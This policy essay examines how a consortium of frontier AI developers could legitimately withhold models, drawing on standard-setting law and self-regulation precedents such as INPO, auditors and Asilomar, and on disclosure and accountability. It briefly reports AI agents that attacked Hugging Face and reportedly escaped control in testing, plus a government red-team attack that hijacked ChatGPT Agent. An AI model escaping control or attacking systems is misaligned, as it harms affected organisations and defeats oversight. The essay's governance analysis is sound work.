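On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the current one. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, it would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four and strengthen the duty to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. The Commission could also turn to other standards organisations when a need was urgent or highly specialised, a role that an AI industry body might one day want. Eunews'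 *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that the proposal includes binding deadlines and still needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council.

Speed and participation conflict in standard-setting. In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer organisation ANEC warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. The proposed revision would clarify the use of "common specifications", a back-up for when full standards are not ready. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, recommends using these only in well-defined exceptional cases, with clearer safeguards for transparency and inclusiveness. An AI consortium that wanted an emergency procedure could reasonably accept similar conditions.

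### The right to read the rules

Standards bodies often fund their work partly by selling the standards, so someone may have to buy the text of a rule that affects them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this in Europe by asking the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused on copyright grounds.

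On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in their favour. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the Commission had to disclose these four because of an overriding public interest. People need to be able to check what the law requires of them and of the companies whose products they use.

BusinessEurope (2025), a federation of employers' organisations, complained that the ruling had endangered Europe's relationship with international standards bodies, which worry about their copyright. It asked for a legal basis for compensating those who pay to develop standards. The request is fair, because experts' time costs money and free access removes some of the income that pays for it. But it concerns who should pay, and a reader who cannot afford a standard still needs to know what it requires. The Commission's October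 proposal would write free access into the regulation.

American policy is less demanding. The Office of Management and Budget asks agencies to consider whether a standard is "reasonably available" and counts free read-only access in a standards body's favour, but agencies can still use a standard that lacks such access.

The Court's reasoning would not automatically apply to a consortium's private threshold, because EU law gives that threshold no legal effect. The hospital would still be in a similar position, because a rule would prevent it from buying a model and, without the text, it could not tell whether the companies had followed the rule or made an exception. AI companies seldom depend on selling their safety thresholds, so the consortium would also lack the standards bodies' financial excuse for not publishing them.

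### What carries over to a release decision

A standard is a rule for repeated use, and the European Union's definition adds that compliance is not compulsory. A joint decision to withhold one model until March meets neither condition, because it applies only once and a hospital that wants the model cannot choose to ignore it. In *Allied Tube*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that joint efforts to enforce private product standards face stricter antitrust scrutiny than mere agreement on them. Calling an agreement on releases a standard would therefore not give it the acceptance that ordinary standards have.

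The procedures are most useful for setting general tests and thresholds, which the companies can do before any particular model is ready. Suppose the consortium develops a test that counts how many known flaws a model can exploit in a set of 100 programs, and the members agree to withhold any model that exploits more than 50. Engineers can largely settle how to run the test and whether it gives consistent results, but the choice of 50 is a judgement about how much danger is acceptable.

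In Circular A-119, the Office of Management and Budget similarly expects agencies to give less scrutiny to mainly empirical methods of measurement and testing than to standards that involve less objective factors. ANEC wants standardisation to remain a technical tool that follows political decisions. BEUC and ANEC's joint paper *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) calls for a law that sets the principles and boundaries of standardisation. A balanced committee could therefore write the test with a fairly good claim to authority, but it should let a public body set the limit, or at least seek that body's approval for it.

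Speed is a problem even for the general part. Under ANSI's rules, a project that someone challenges can take 30 days for the first comments, up to 90 more for the two sides to meet, and 60 for comments on the draft. That is up to 180 days, not counting time to write the draft or answer objections. A competitor could well have a comparable model by then, so the consortium would have to start writing its threshold long before any member had a model near it.

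Once the threshold exists, the decision on a single model can be much quicker. The consortium could adapt the standards bodies' procedures in this way:

| Procedure | For the shared test and threshold | For a decision on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Publish the plan and the draft | Tell the developer at once, and announce the review without describing unrepaired flaws |
| Balance | Give developers no more than a third of the seats | Use a small panel with no ties to any developer |
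| Objections | Answer them in public | Hear the developer, and someone who speaks for the people who want the model |
| Vote | Require two-thirds, with enough outsiders voting | Allow a simple majority and record the reasons of both sides |
| Appeal | Allow weeks or months | Decide within days, and consider the evidence as well as the procedure |

A fast procedure for emergencies gives its users a reason to call every decision urgent. The consortium would be avoiding the slower procedure if it sent nine of its first ten decisions to the emergency panel because it had never finished writing the threshold. The panel should also have to measure the model against the published threshold. If it finds a danger that the threshold does not cover, it could order a short delay while the full committee considers a new rule.

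Secret evidence is harder to accommodate. ANSI requires standards bodies to show unresolved objections to all voting members, who can then reconsider their votes. A panel deciding whether to withhold a model cannot safely share evidence of an unrepaired software flaw that widely. It could show the evidence to a few independent experts and publish it once the software's makers have repaired the flaw. The hospital still could not itself contest the evidence while the decision mattered to it. One of the experts would have to do so on its behalf. The hospitals should choose that expert, because one chosen by the consortium might be reluctant to oppose the companies that could reappoint them.

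## What happened when professions and hazardous industries policed themselves

Even if the rule were written fairly, a developer consortium would have to enforce it against its own members, some of whom would lose a lot of money by obeying. Doctors, auditors, nuclear operators, chemical makers and geneticists have all tried to restrain their colleagues or competitors, with very different results.

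### The bargain

Under self-regulation, firms or professionals make and enforce their own rules. It is usually justified as a bargain. Patients can rarely tell whether a surgeon operated well, since some patients die even when the operation is done well. The public therefore lets surgeons judge one another's work and decide who may practise, and in return the profession promises to put patients' interests ahead of its members' interests. In 1975 an official British inquiry led by Alec Merrison described the regulation of doctors as a contract of this kind.

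The weakness of professional self-regulation is that people who cannot judge surgery cannot easily judge whether surgeons are policing it honestly. They tend to find out that the profession has broken its promise to do so only after a scandal.

AI developers could offer the public a similar bargain, since they know their models best. But Parliament set the terms for doctors in a statute and can change them. No legislature has made such an agreement with AI companies, so a consortium would be taking the autonomy first and then asking the public to trust its promise.

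### How British doctors lost their majority

Parliament created the General Medical Council (GMC) in 1858. According to the Gosport Independent Panel's report on patients' deaths at a Hampshire hospital, only the GMC can strike a doctor off the register in the United Kingdom. Doctors held most of the council's seats for a century and a half. After a reform in 2003, 21 of its 35 members were doctors, and other doctors had elected 19 of them.

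Many people already distrusted the medical profession's self-regulation. Sir Donald Irvine, then president of the General Medical Council, told the Bristol Inquiry into children's deaths after heart surgery that the profession's institutions had appeared "unduly protective of doctors rather than patients".

The case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester who murdered at least 215 of his patients, ended the doctors' majority on the General Medical Council (GMC). In 1976 the GMC had heard that he was addicted to drugs and let him off with a warning (*Shipman Inquiry reprimands medical profession*). A judge, Dame Janet Smith, later examined how the GMC had handled complaints over 23 years. She did not blame it for the murders, because nobody had sent it the information that might have exposed him (The Independent's *Shipman report finds doctors put own interests ahead of patients*).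 But she found that it had "focused too much on being fair to doctors" (quoted in The Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog*).

Her explanation was that many doctors thought the GMC existed to represent them, when its job was to regulate them. A council member elected by doctors could easily make the same mistake. She recommended that doctors lose their majority on the council (The Independent's *Shipman inquiry damns doctors' watchdog*). The British Medical Association, which does represent doctors, replied that changes since Shipman's conviction justified keeping professionally led regulation (4NI's *Shipman inquiry recommends changes to GMC*). The government ordered a review of the GMC's role, and from 2009 the council had twelve doctors and twelve lay members. An independent commission appointed all of them, so doctors no longer elected any members. In 2012 the GMC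 moved its hearings to a separate tribunal service and began periodic checks on whether each doctor was still fit to practise.

It is hard to tell whether these reforms made patients safer. Shipman was an extreme case, and a careful murderer might deceive any regulator. The inquiry is better evidence of how the council usually behaved, because it also covered two decades of ordinary complaints. It found that the council's members were too fair to fellow doctors, more than that they were corrupt. Delegates from four AI developers could show one another the same sympathy without noticing. The reform also kept doctors in half the seats, so the council could have both independence and medical expertise.

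### American auditors and the review that found nothing wrong

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays the auditor. From 1977, the large American audit firms also reviewed one another's work every three years, under a Public Oversight Board that the profession funded. No major firm ever failed a review. The reviewers knew that another of the few big firms would soon review them, and the reviews generally left out audits that were already in litigation, which were often the worst.

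Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing both sums if it upset Enron's managers. Enron had hidden large debts in partnerships outside its accounts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Within weeks, another of the five firms, Deloitte & Touche, completed a favourable review of Andersen's audit practice. By then, Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, after Andersen had collapsed.

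Congress replaced the system in July 2002. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body under the control of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC appoints the board's five members, no more than two of whom may be accountants, and approves its rules and budget. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. The Act also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

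The new inspectors found much more than the old reviewers had. In 2022 they found significant deficiencies in about 40% of the audits they examined. They pick risky audits, so the figure doesn't describe auditing as a whole, but it does suggest that the earlier reviewers had not looked very hard. Public oversight has problems too. Some of the board's employees leaked plans for inspecting KPMG's audits to KPMG, another large audit firm, which paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

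Under the White House Accord, each AI company hires its own outside auditor, as Enron did. If the companies audited one another's models instead, they would be in much the same position as the five audit firms were in 2001.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Executives at other utilities saw that one badly run plant could end the whole industry. A presidential commission advised the industry to police its own standards of excellence, in addition to strict public rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman explained, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, 2008). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the fullest history of what followed, Rees considers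 INPO a surprising success for self-regulation.

In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in detail because it hoped the oil industry might copy them. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent staff, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two on the site. The inspectors watched operators at work and in simulators, and avoided checklists because they encourage box-ticking.

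INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 led to a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner with other guests, INPO announced only the sites graded 1.

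Grades also affected insurance costs, because the utilities' mutual insurer could look at them and charged better plants lower premiums. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and the commission thought the insurer would soon discuss cancelling its cover.

INPO showed its strength at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in late 1984, its inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including operators asleep at work. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and sterner letters. Its concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to order a shutdown. Although only the NRC had the legal power to keep the plant closed, a panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs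 in 1988.

Since the 1980s, the US nuclear industry has had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and a measure of collective radiation exposure has fallen by a factor of six. The country has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was regulating and inspecting the same plants throughout.

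The Union of Concerned Scientists asked whether the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could be impartial when the industry paid for it. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the campaign group POGO, accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of leaving the industry to regulate itself. If that was true, INPO may have achieved more by itself than its admirers think, but people living near a plant could not have checked, because INPO does not publish the grades it gives plants. Its defenders say this secrecy is useful because it encourages operators to admit mistakes. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among the features that make its accountability system work.

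Following INPO's advice also tends to save money. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A 1998 MIT study found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. AI developers may also gain customers by improving their safeguards, but they give up sales when they withhold a finished model.

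INPO now faces companies with less to lose. In April 2026 only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactor designs had joined its scheme for suppliers. Aalo Atomics thought it was too early to commit fully. But in July, TerraPower became the first developer of an advanced reactor to join INPO as an operating member (Marlin (2026), in *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). Meanwhile the NRC was planning fewer inspections, partly because its chairman considered the industry's safety culture extremely robust. That confidence rests on the record of the established utilities, which is weak evidence about companies that have never run a reactor.

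### Chemical makers and the velvet glove

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which the main American trade association adopted in 1989. The association's members had to accept ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, such as planning for emergencies and reducing waste. They set their own targets, assessed their own progress and reported it once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel members that failed to comply, but by 2000 it had never done so.

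*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) is the best-known test of the programme. American factories above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox collected these reports for 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of each size and type would normally release, and measured whether each firm was above or below that level and how this changed from year to year.

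King and Lenox found that the firms that joined were dirtier than similar firms to begin with, and afterwards improved more slowly than firms outside the programme. The second finding was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for fixed differences between firms. However, that method can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and most members had been in from the start. The safer conclusion is therefore that members did not improve faster than other firms, not that membership made them worse. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half in those years, so a trade association that looked only at its own members could easily have reported success.

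King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked as a smoke screen. If every member displays the same commitment, outsiders find it harder to tell which members perform badly, so a firm with a poor record has good reason to join and then do little.

In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of firm that choose to join the programme. They estimated that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside it. Since the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, the difference was equal to roughly four years of cuts.

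The same two economists found that members had fewer accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates a reduction of 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year by one method and 0.66 by another. These estimates are too far apart to settle the size of the benefit, but both favour the programme. The programme may have done better on accidents than on slow releases of chemicals because an explosion makes the news under the company's name, while few people trace a slow release to a particular plant. A consortium of AI developers might likewise do better at preventing spectacular misuse than at avoiding unnecessary refusals, which hardly anybody notices.

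The trade association responded to criticism by replacing the codes with a new management system and, in 2005, making independent certification compulsory. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 plants before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. Outside certification is apparently not enough to reduce accidents if it mainly confirms that a company has a management system.

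Responsible Care seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more financial harm to the others after Bhopal than before, and that this harm shrank once the programme existed. The companies wanted protection from one another's accidents and apparently got it without cleaning up any faster than their competitors. A fall in public anger after a consortium's launch would therefore be poor evidence that its models had become safer.

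### Geneticists agree to wait

None of these bodies existed to keep a new technology from the public. The closest precedent for a joint decision to hold back comes from biology. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. In a letter published in July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can multiply in bacteria.

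The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone has established, laboratories obeyed it. They were few and knew one another, and the restriction was narrow and temporary. A laboratory that cheated would have had trouble publishing its results and might have lost the public grants it depended on. There was also very little money in gene-splicing yet. Genentech, the first company to build a business on the technique, was founded in 1976.

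In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide what should replace the moratorium. The organisers chose whom to invite. Nearly all the guests were scientists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over. Nobody represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, so that the meeting could concentrate on laboratory safety.

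The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in under four days. The scientists decided that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments would still have to wait. But the people who wanted to do the research had also chosen which of its consequences to discuss. A consortium could likewise debate at length whether a model helps hackers without ever asking whether small hospitals should have it.

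In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar proposals into guidelines for everyone it funded. Voluntary restraint had lasted less than two years before a public agency took over the rules, which still didn't cover private companies. No known disaster followed, and from the late 1970s the NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated that most of this work was less dangerous than scientists had feared. The pause may have been more cautious than necessary, but it did little harm because it was short.

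Some people who lived near the laboratories still objected. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky gene-splicing experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings in the summer of 1976, and the city council asked for a three-month halt, which it later extended. The city then appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. A heating-oil dealer chaired it, and its members included a structural engineer and a nurse. The board heard from scientists on both sides over several months.

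In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead, with some safeguards beyond the federal ones. The council made the recommendations law in February and applied them to every laboratory in the city, including private ones. The residents on the board ended up quite close to the scientists on the technical questions, but they also held that the search for knowledge does not justify putting people at risk unless informed citizens accept the risk. Unlike the invited participants at Asilomar, the residents had been appointed by an elected council, which then voted on their advice.

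Berg's colleagues postponed their own experiments and asked others to do the same, a burden that fell mainly on scientists. If the four companies jointly withheld a model, much of the harm would fall on people like the hospital's patients. The companies would therefore need more authority than the scientists had, and the scientists did not have enough to settle the matter for Cambridge.

### What separated the successes from the failures

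Andrew King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, has looked for features that effective programmes share. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that these programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, evaluate compliance impartially, and have a forum for changing the rules. The history of doctors, auditors and geneticists supports the first two features and adds others.

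| Condition | Where it held | Where it was weak | Frontier AI companies, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public body can punish a member | The NRC could close a nuclear plant. | The chemical association had expelled nobody by 2000. | Some states have laws, but no US agency has a general power to block a release. |
| Inspectors do not depend on the company they inspect | INPO barred a utility's own staff from inspecting its plants. | Audit firms took turns reviewing each other. | Companies choose their own auditors under the Accord. |
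| One member's failure hurts the rest | Utilities feared another Three Mile Island. | An audit firm could take a disgraced competitor's clients. | Partly: scandals bring regulation for all, but customers can switch. |
| Obeying costs members little | Safer reactors also ran more reliably. | Andersen risked $52 million a year if it upset Enron. | Often not, if the rule keeps a finished model off the market. |
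| Outsiders can measure results | Public pollution records exposed Responsible Care. | Patients could not see how the GMC weighed complaints. | Only in part, since companies hold most of the evidence. |

The first condition is probably the most important. The National Commission studied INPO with some enthusiasm but concluded that self-policing should supplement government regulation, not replace it. As a warning, it cited a voluntary SEC programme that in 2004 left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed", after banks had failed to foresee the collapse of the housing market. King and Lenox explain the difference between INPO and Responsible Care in much the same way. INPO could rely on the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and which could punish a utility that ignored INPO.

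AI companies already face some public oversight. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* listed federal testing before release and new laws in California, New York and Illinois among the existing building blocks. But companies take part in the federal testing by agreement, and a regulator that needs a company's permission cannot do what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for nuclear power. The planned AI standards body also lacks the public power that statutes give to self-regulatory bodies for securities brokers and electricity reliability.

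Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful about voluntary bodies. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, they draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and argue that industry consortia can play an important part in AI safety. Some of their recommendations are for national regulators, so they do not expect companies to manage alone. They chose two industries in which consortia had been key to improving safety, so their lessons are useful for designing such a body but are poor evidence of how often one succeeds. A study of only chemicals and auditing would probably have reached a much more pessimistic conclusion.

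### Whether AI is too different for the comparison

AI changes much faster than nuclear power. INPO took nine years to show that it could force out a utility's management, and it returned to each site every two years because reactors hardly change in between. An AI developer might replace its best model several times before a second inspection. This pace is a fair objection to copying INPO's timetable, but it makes inspection harder for governments as well as competitors. It is also a good argument for embedded evaluators, who would already be on site when a new model appeared.

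AI developers are also fewer in number, which appears to be an advantage. INPO was overseeing 26 utilities when the National Commission studied it, and the American chemical association had about 180 members in 2000. ARI, an American advocacy group, limits its plan for AI regulation to a handful of developers that have used very large amounts of computing power on a model and spent at least $100 million in a year. A small group can agree more easily, and its largest members may be willing to pay for what benefits everyone. But with only four members, the consortium could hardly expel one without losing much of its control over the market, and every inspector from inside the industry would work for a direct competitor. A small membership is also less useful if capable developers remain outside, as some new reactor companies have.

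The hardest difference to judge is how closely the companies' fates are tied together. Some people in the industry think a disaster caused by one frontier model would bring severe regulation on all of them, or do far worse. If they are right, AI companies depend on each other's safety even more than the utilities did. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive responded by proposing limits for the whole industry, much as the utilities responded to Three Mile Island.

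But utilities in 1979 mostly served separate territories, so one gained nothing when another had problems. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a company that holds back can lose them to a less cautious rival. RAND, an American research institute, cites this pressure as a reason to doubt that self-regulation will be enough to keep frontier AI secure. Fear of a common disaster may also be weakest when it matters most, because a company a few weeks from overtaking its rivals has the most to gain from taking a risk.

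Legislation created part of the utilities' shared fate. Reddy, a commentator on AI policy, points out that under the Price-Anderson Act each nuclear operator may have to help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant. Every utility therefore had money at stake in how well the others ran their reactors. Congress could impose a similar duty on AI developers, which would give them a much stronger reason to inspect one another properly. Congress would first have to decide which accidents count and how much each company owes, and the companies could not settle those questions among themselves on behalf of the people claiming the money.

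## What the companies must disclose, and who can call them to account

The four companies may publish a long and honest explanation when they refuse the hospital their model, but the hospital can disagree with all of it and still not get the model. The explanation helps the hospital only if someone can question the companies about it and then either make them change the decision or penalize them for it.

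### Explaining, being judged and facing consequences

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* divides accountability into three stages. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a particular forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

The consequences can include a fine, a veto, a forced resignation or bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot punish mismanagement, but a parliament that reads the ombudsman's report can.

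A consortium that posts its reasons on a website is transparent but not accountable, because nobody in particular has the job of scrutinising them. Consulting hospitals before a vote doesn't make it accountable either. Bovens classes that as participation, since accountability concerns what an actor has already done. He accepts that an actor can impose the duty to explain on itself, so a voluntary audit may count, but the actor must feel obliged to give the account. A consortium that could cancel its audit when the questions became awkward would be unlikely to meet that condition.

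Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, contrast two views of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account: the people who entrusted them with power, or the people affected by their actions. The companies would have set up the consortium and given it its power, so it could be fully accountable to them without being accountable at all to the hospital affected by its decisions.

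Grant and Keohane list seven ways to hold the powerful to account. A superior can discipline a subordinate (hierarchical), one organisation can oversee another (supervisory), and a funder can stop paying (fiscal). Courts can enforce rules (legal), and investors and customers can leave (market). Similar organisations can judge one another (peer), and anyone can think less of an organisation that behaves badly (public reputational).

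### What each group can impose

| Who | Main mechanism | What they can impose on a joint release decision | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards | Hierarchical | Order their own company to delay a model or leave the pact, and dismiss executives | No board controls the other members |
| Investors | Fiscal and market | Withhold money, sell shares or vote out directors | A delay costs them money, but an unfair refusal may not |
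| Employees | Reputational | Resign, object publicly or report lawbreaking | Their employer can dismiss them |
| Customers | Market | Buy from someone else | The pact may include every good supplier |
| Courts | Legal | Strike down the pact, award damages or order safer conduct | A case can outlast the decision by years |
| Regulators | Supervisory and legal | Demand documents, seek fines and, in some places, stop a release | Their powers differ greatly between countries |
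| Legislatures | Supervisory | Question executives, and forbid, license or replace the consortium | They are slow, and their laws mostly stop at the border |

A board can act faster than anyone outside the company. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee that can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria. A board's power can fail if staff and investors resist it, as happened in 2023 when OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive.

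Public officials can make a board's power harder to remove. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI that its restructuring plan was subject to their review (Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*). They later let the plan proceed on conditions, including that the committee keep its authority to halt a release. Even so, the committee governs only OpenAI. If it decided that a pact was treating hospitals unfairly, it could take OpenAI out of the pact but not change what the other members did.

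Employees are often the first to know about a bad decision. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) forbids retaliation against employees who work on the most serious risks and report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The law does not include outside evaluators among these recipients. This omission may matter in practice, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the ostensible reason was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the researchers' former colleagues have good reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

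Courts and public prosecutors have the strongest powers to make a company disclose information and change its conduct. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state had served an investigative subpoena in October. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents are self-reported and are not confirmed attacks, and no court has yet ruled on the state's claims. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

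The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation it proves. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a very small sum for the company. The other remedies could matter far more. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

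Outside the United States, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model sold in the European Union if the model poses a serious risk. Someone who has been refused a model has far fewer options, because nearly all these powers help people who fear a release. A court could strike down the pact as a restraint of trade, but it would rarely order any of the companies to supply the hospital. Each would be free to do so, though a company that had come to like the restriction might continue it alone.

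### What to publish, and when

A forum can't question a decision it has never heard of, so the consortium has to publish a good deal before anyone can hold it to account. It should publish at least the following:

| What | When | What may wait |
|---|---|---|
| Members, funders and the amount each pays | When the consortium starts, and whenever this changes | Nothing |
| The criteria: what it tests, and the score at which members withhold a model | Before any member knows how its own model scored | The test questions, which a developer could train its model to answer |
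| Conflicts of interest, including who sells a competing product | Before the vote | Nothing |
| How each member voted, and any dissent | With the decision | The names of individual employees |
| Reasons, including milder options that the members rejected | With the decision, or within days in an emergency | Passages that would help an attacker |
| Evidence: test results and expected harms on both sides | A summary with the decision, and the rest once the danger has passed | Details of unrepaired flaws |
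| Who received early access, by what criteria, and how many applicants the members refused | When access begins, and monthly after that | The names of recipients that would become targets |
| The date on which the members will review the decision | With the decision | Nothing |

The criteria are worth little if the companies can change them quietly. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before it built a model needing one safety level, it would define the next, stricter level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that by the time the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had dropped this promise without flagging the change in its main version history, though a marked-up document linked from the same page showed it. Anthropic said it had replaced the 2023 policy and that the current one contained thresholds for the next level, but Obsolete found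 these less detailed than the original promise required. A consortium should announce any change to its threshold as prominently as the threshold itself, and say which member's model the change affects.

Dissents are useful to outsiders because the dissenting company has seen the evidence. Suppose three of the four companies vote to withhold the model from small hospitals, and the fourth writes that checking customers' identities would have been enough. The hospitals can then cite an expert argument that they could not have made alone. But the fourth company may hope to sell to hospitals, so the published conflicts of interest should appear beside its dissent.

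The number of refusals is the easiest item to leave out, and probably the best evidence of harm from withholding a model. If 900 hospitals applied and 12 received the model, an official should ask why the companies refused the other 888, which praise from the 12 would not explain.

### What may stay secret

Unrepaired software flaws have to stay secret for a time, and so do details that would help someone steal the model. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for secrecy because it mainly benefits the company, but a developer that had to publish its training methods would give competitors years of its work.

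The companies can often delay publication instead of refusing it. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its staff found two new flaws and combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. The attack could have let someone remotely control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI published a description that September, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The public learned about the flaws without criminals learning first, and the Center had seen the evidence in the meantime. But the testing depended on a voluntary agreement, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

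An outside reviewer can also check whether a company has redacted too much. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, both the redacted and unredacted versions of its risk report, so METR could compare them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), however, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. This may have persuaded more companies to take part, but it gave the companies being assessed the final say over what stayed secret.

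Keeping results secret for a whole class of models is harder to defend than cutting a passage from an assessment. According to thezvi, OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, one of its new evaluators, bars Transluce from sharing results about internal-only models with the public. If a consortium adopted the same rule, it could keep an assessment secret by not releasing the model. It would be better to publish the conclusion, give the full evidence to a public body in confidence, and let the evaluator say whether the cuts make the conclusion misleading.

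### What the law requires

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons;
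- publish a report when they release a new frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic risks and of any outside evaluators' role;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

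A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed, justify the removal as far as it can, and keep the full version for five years. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

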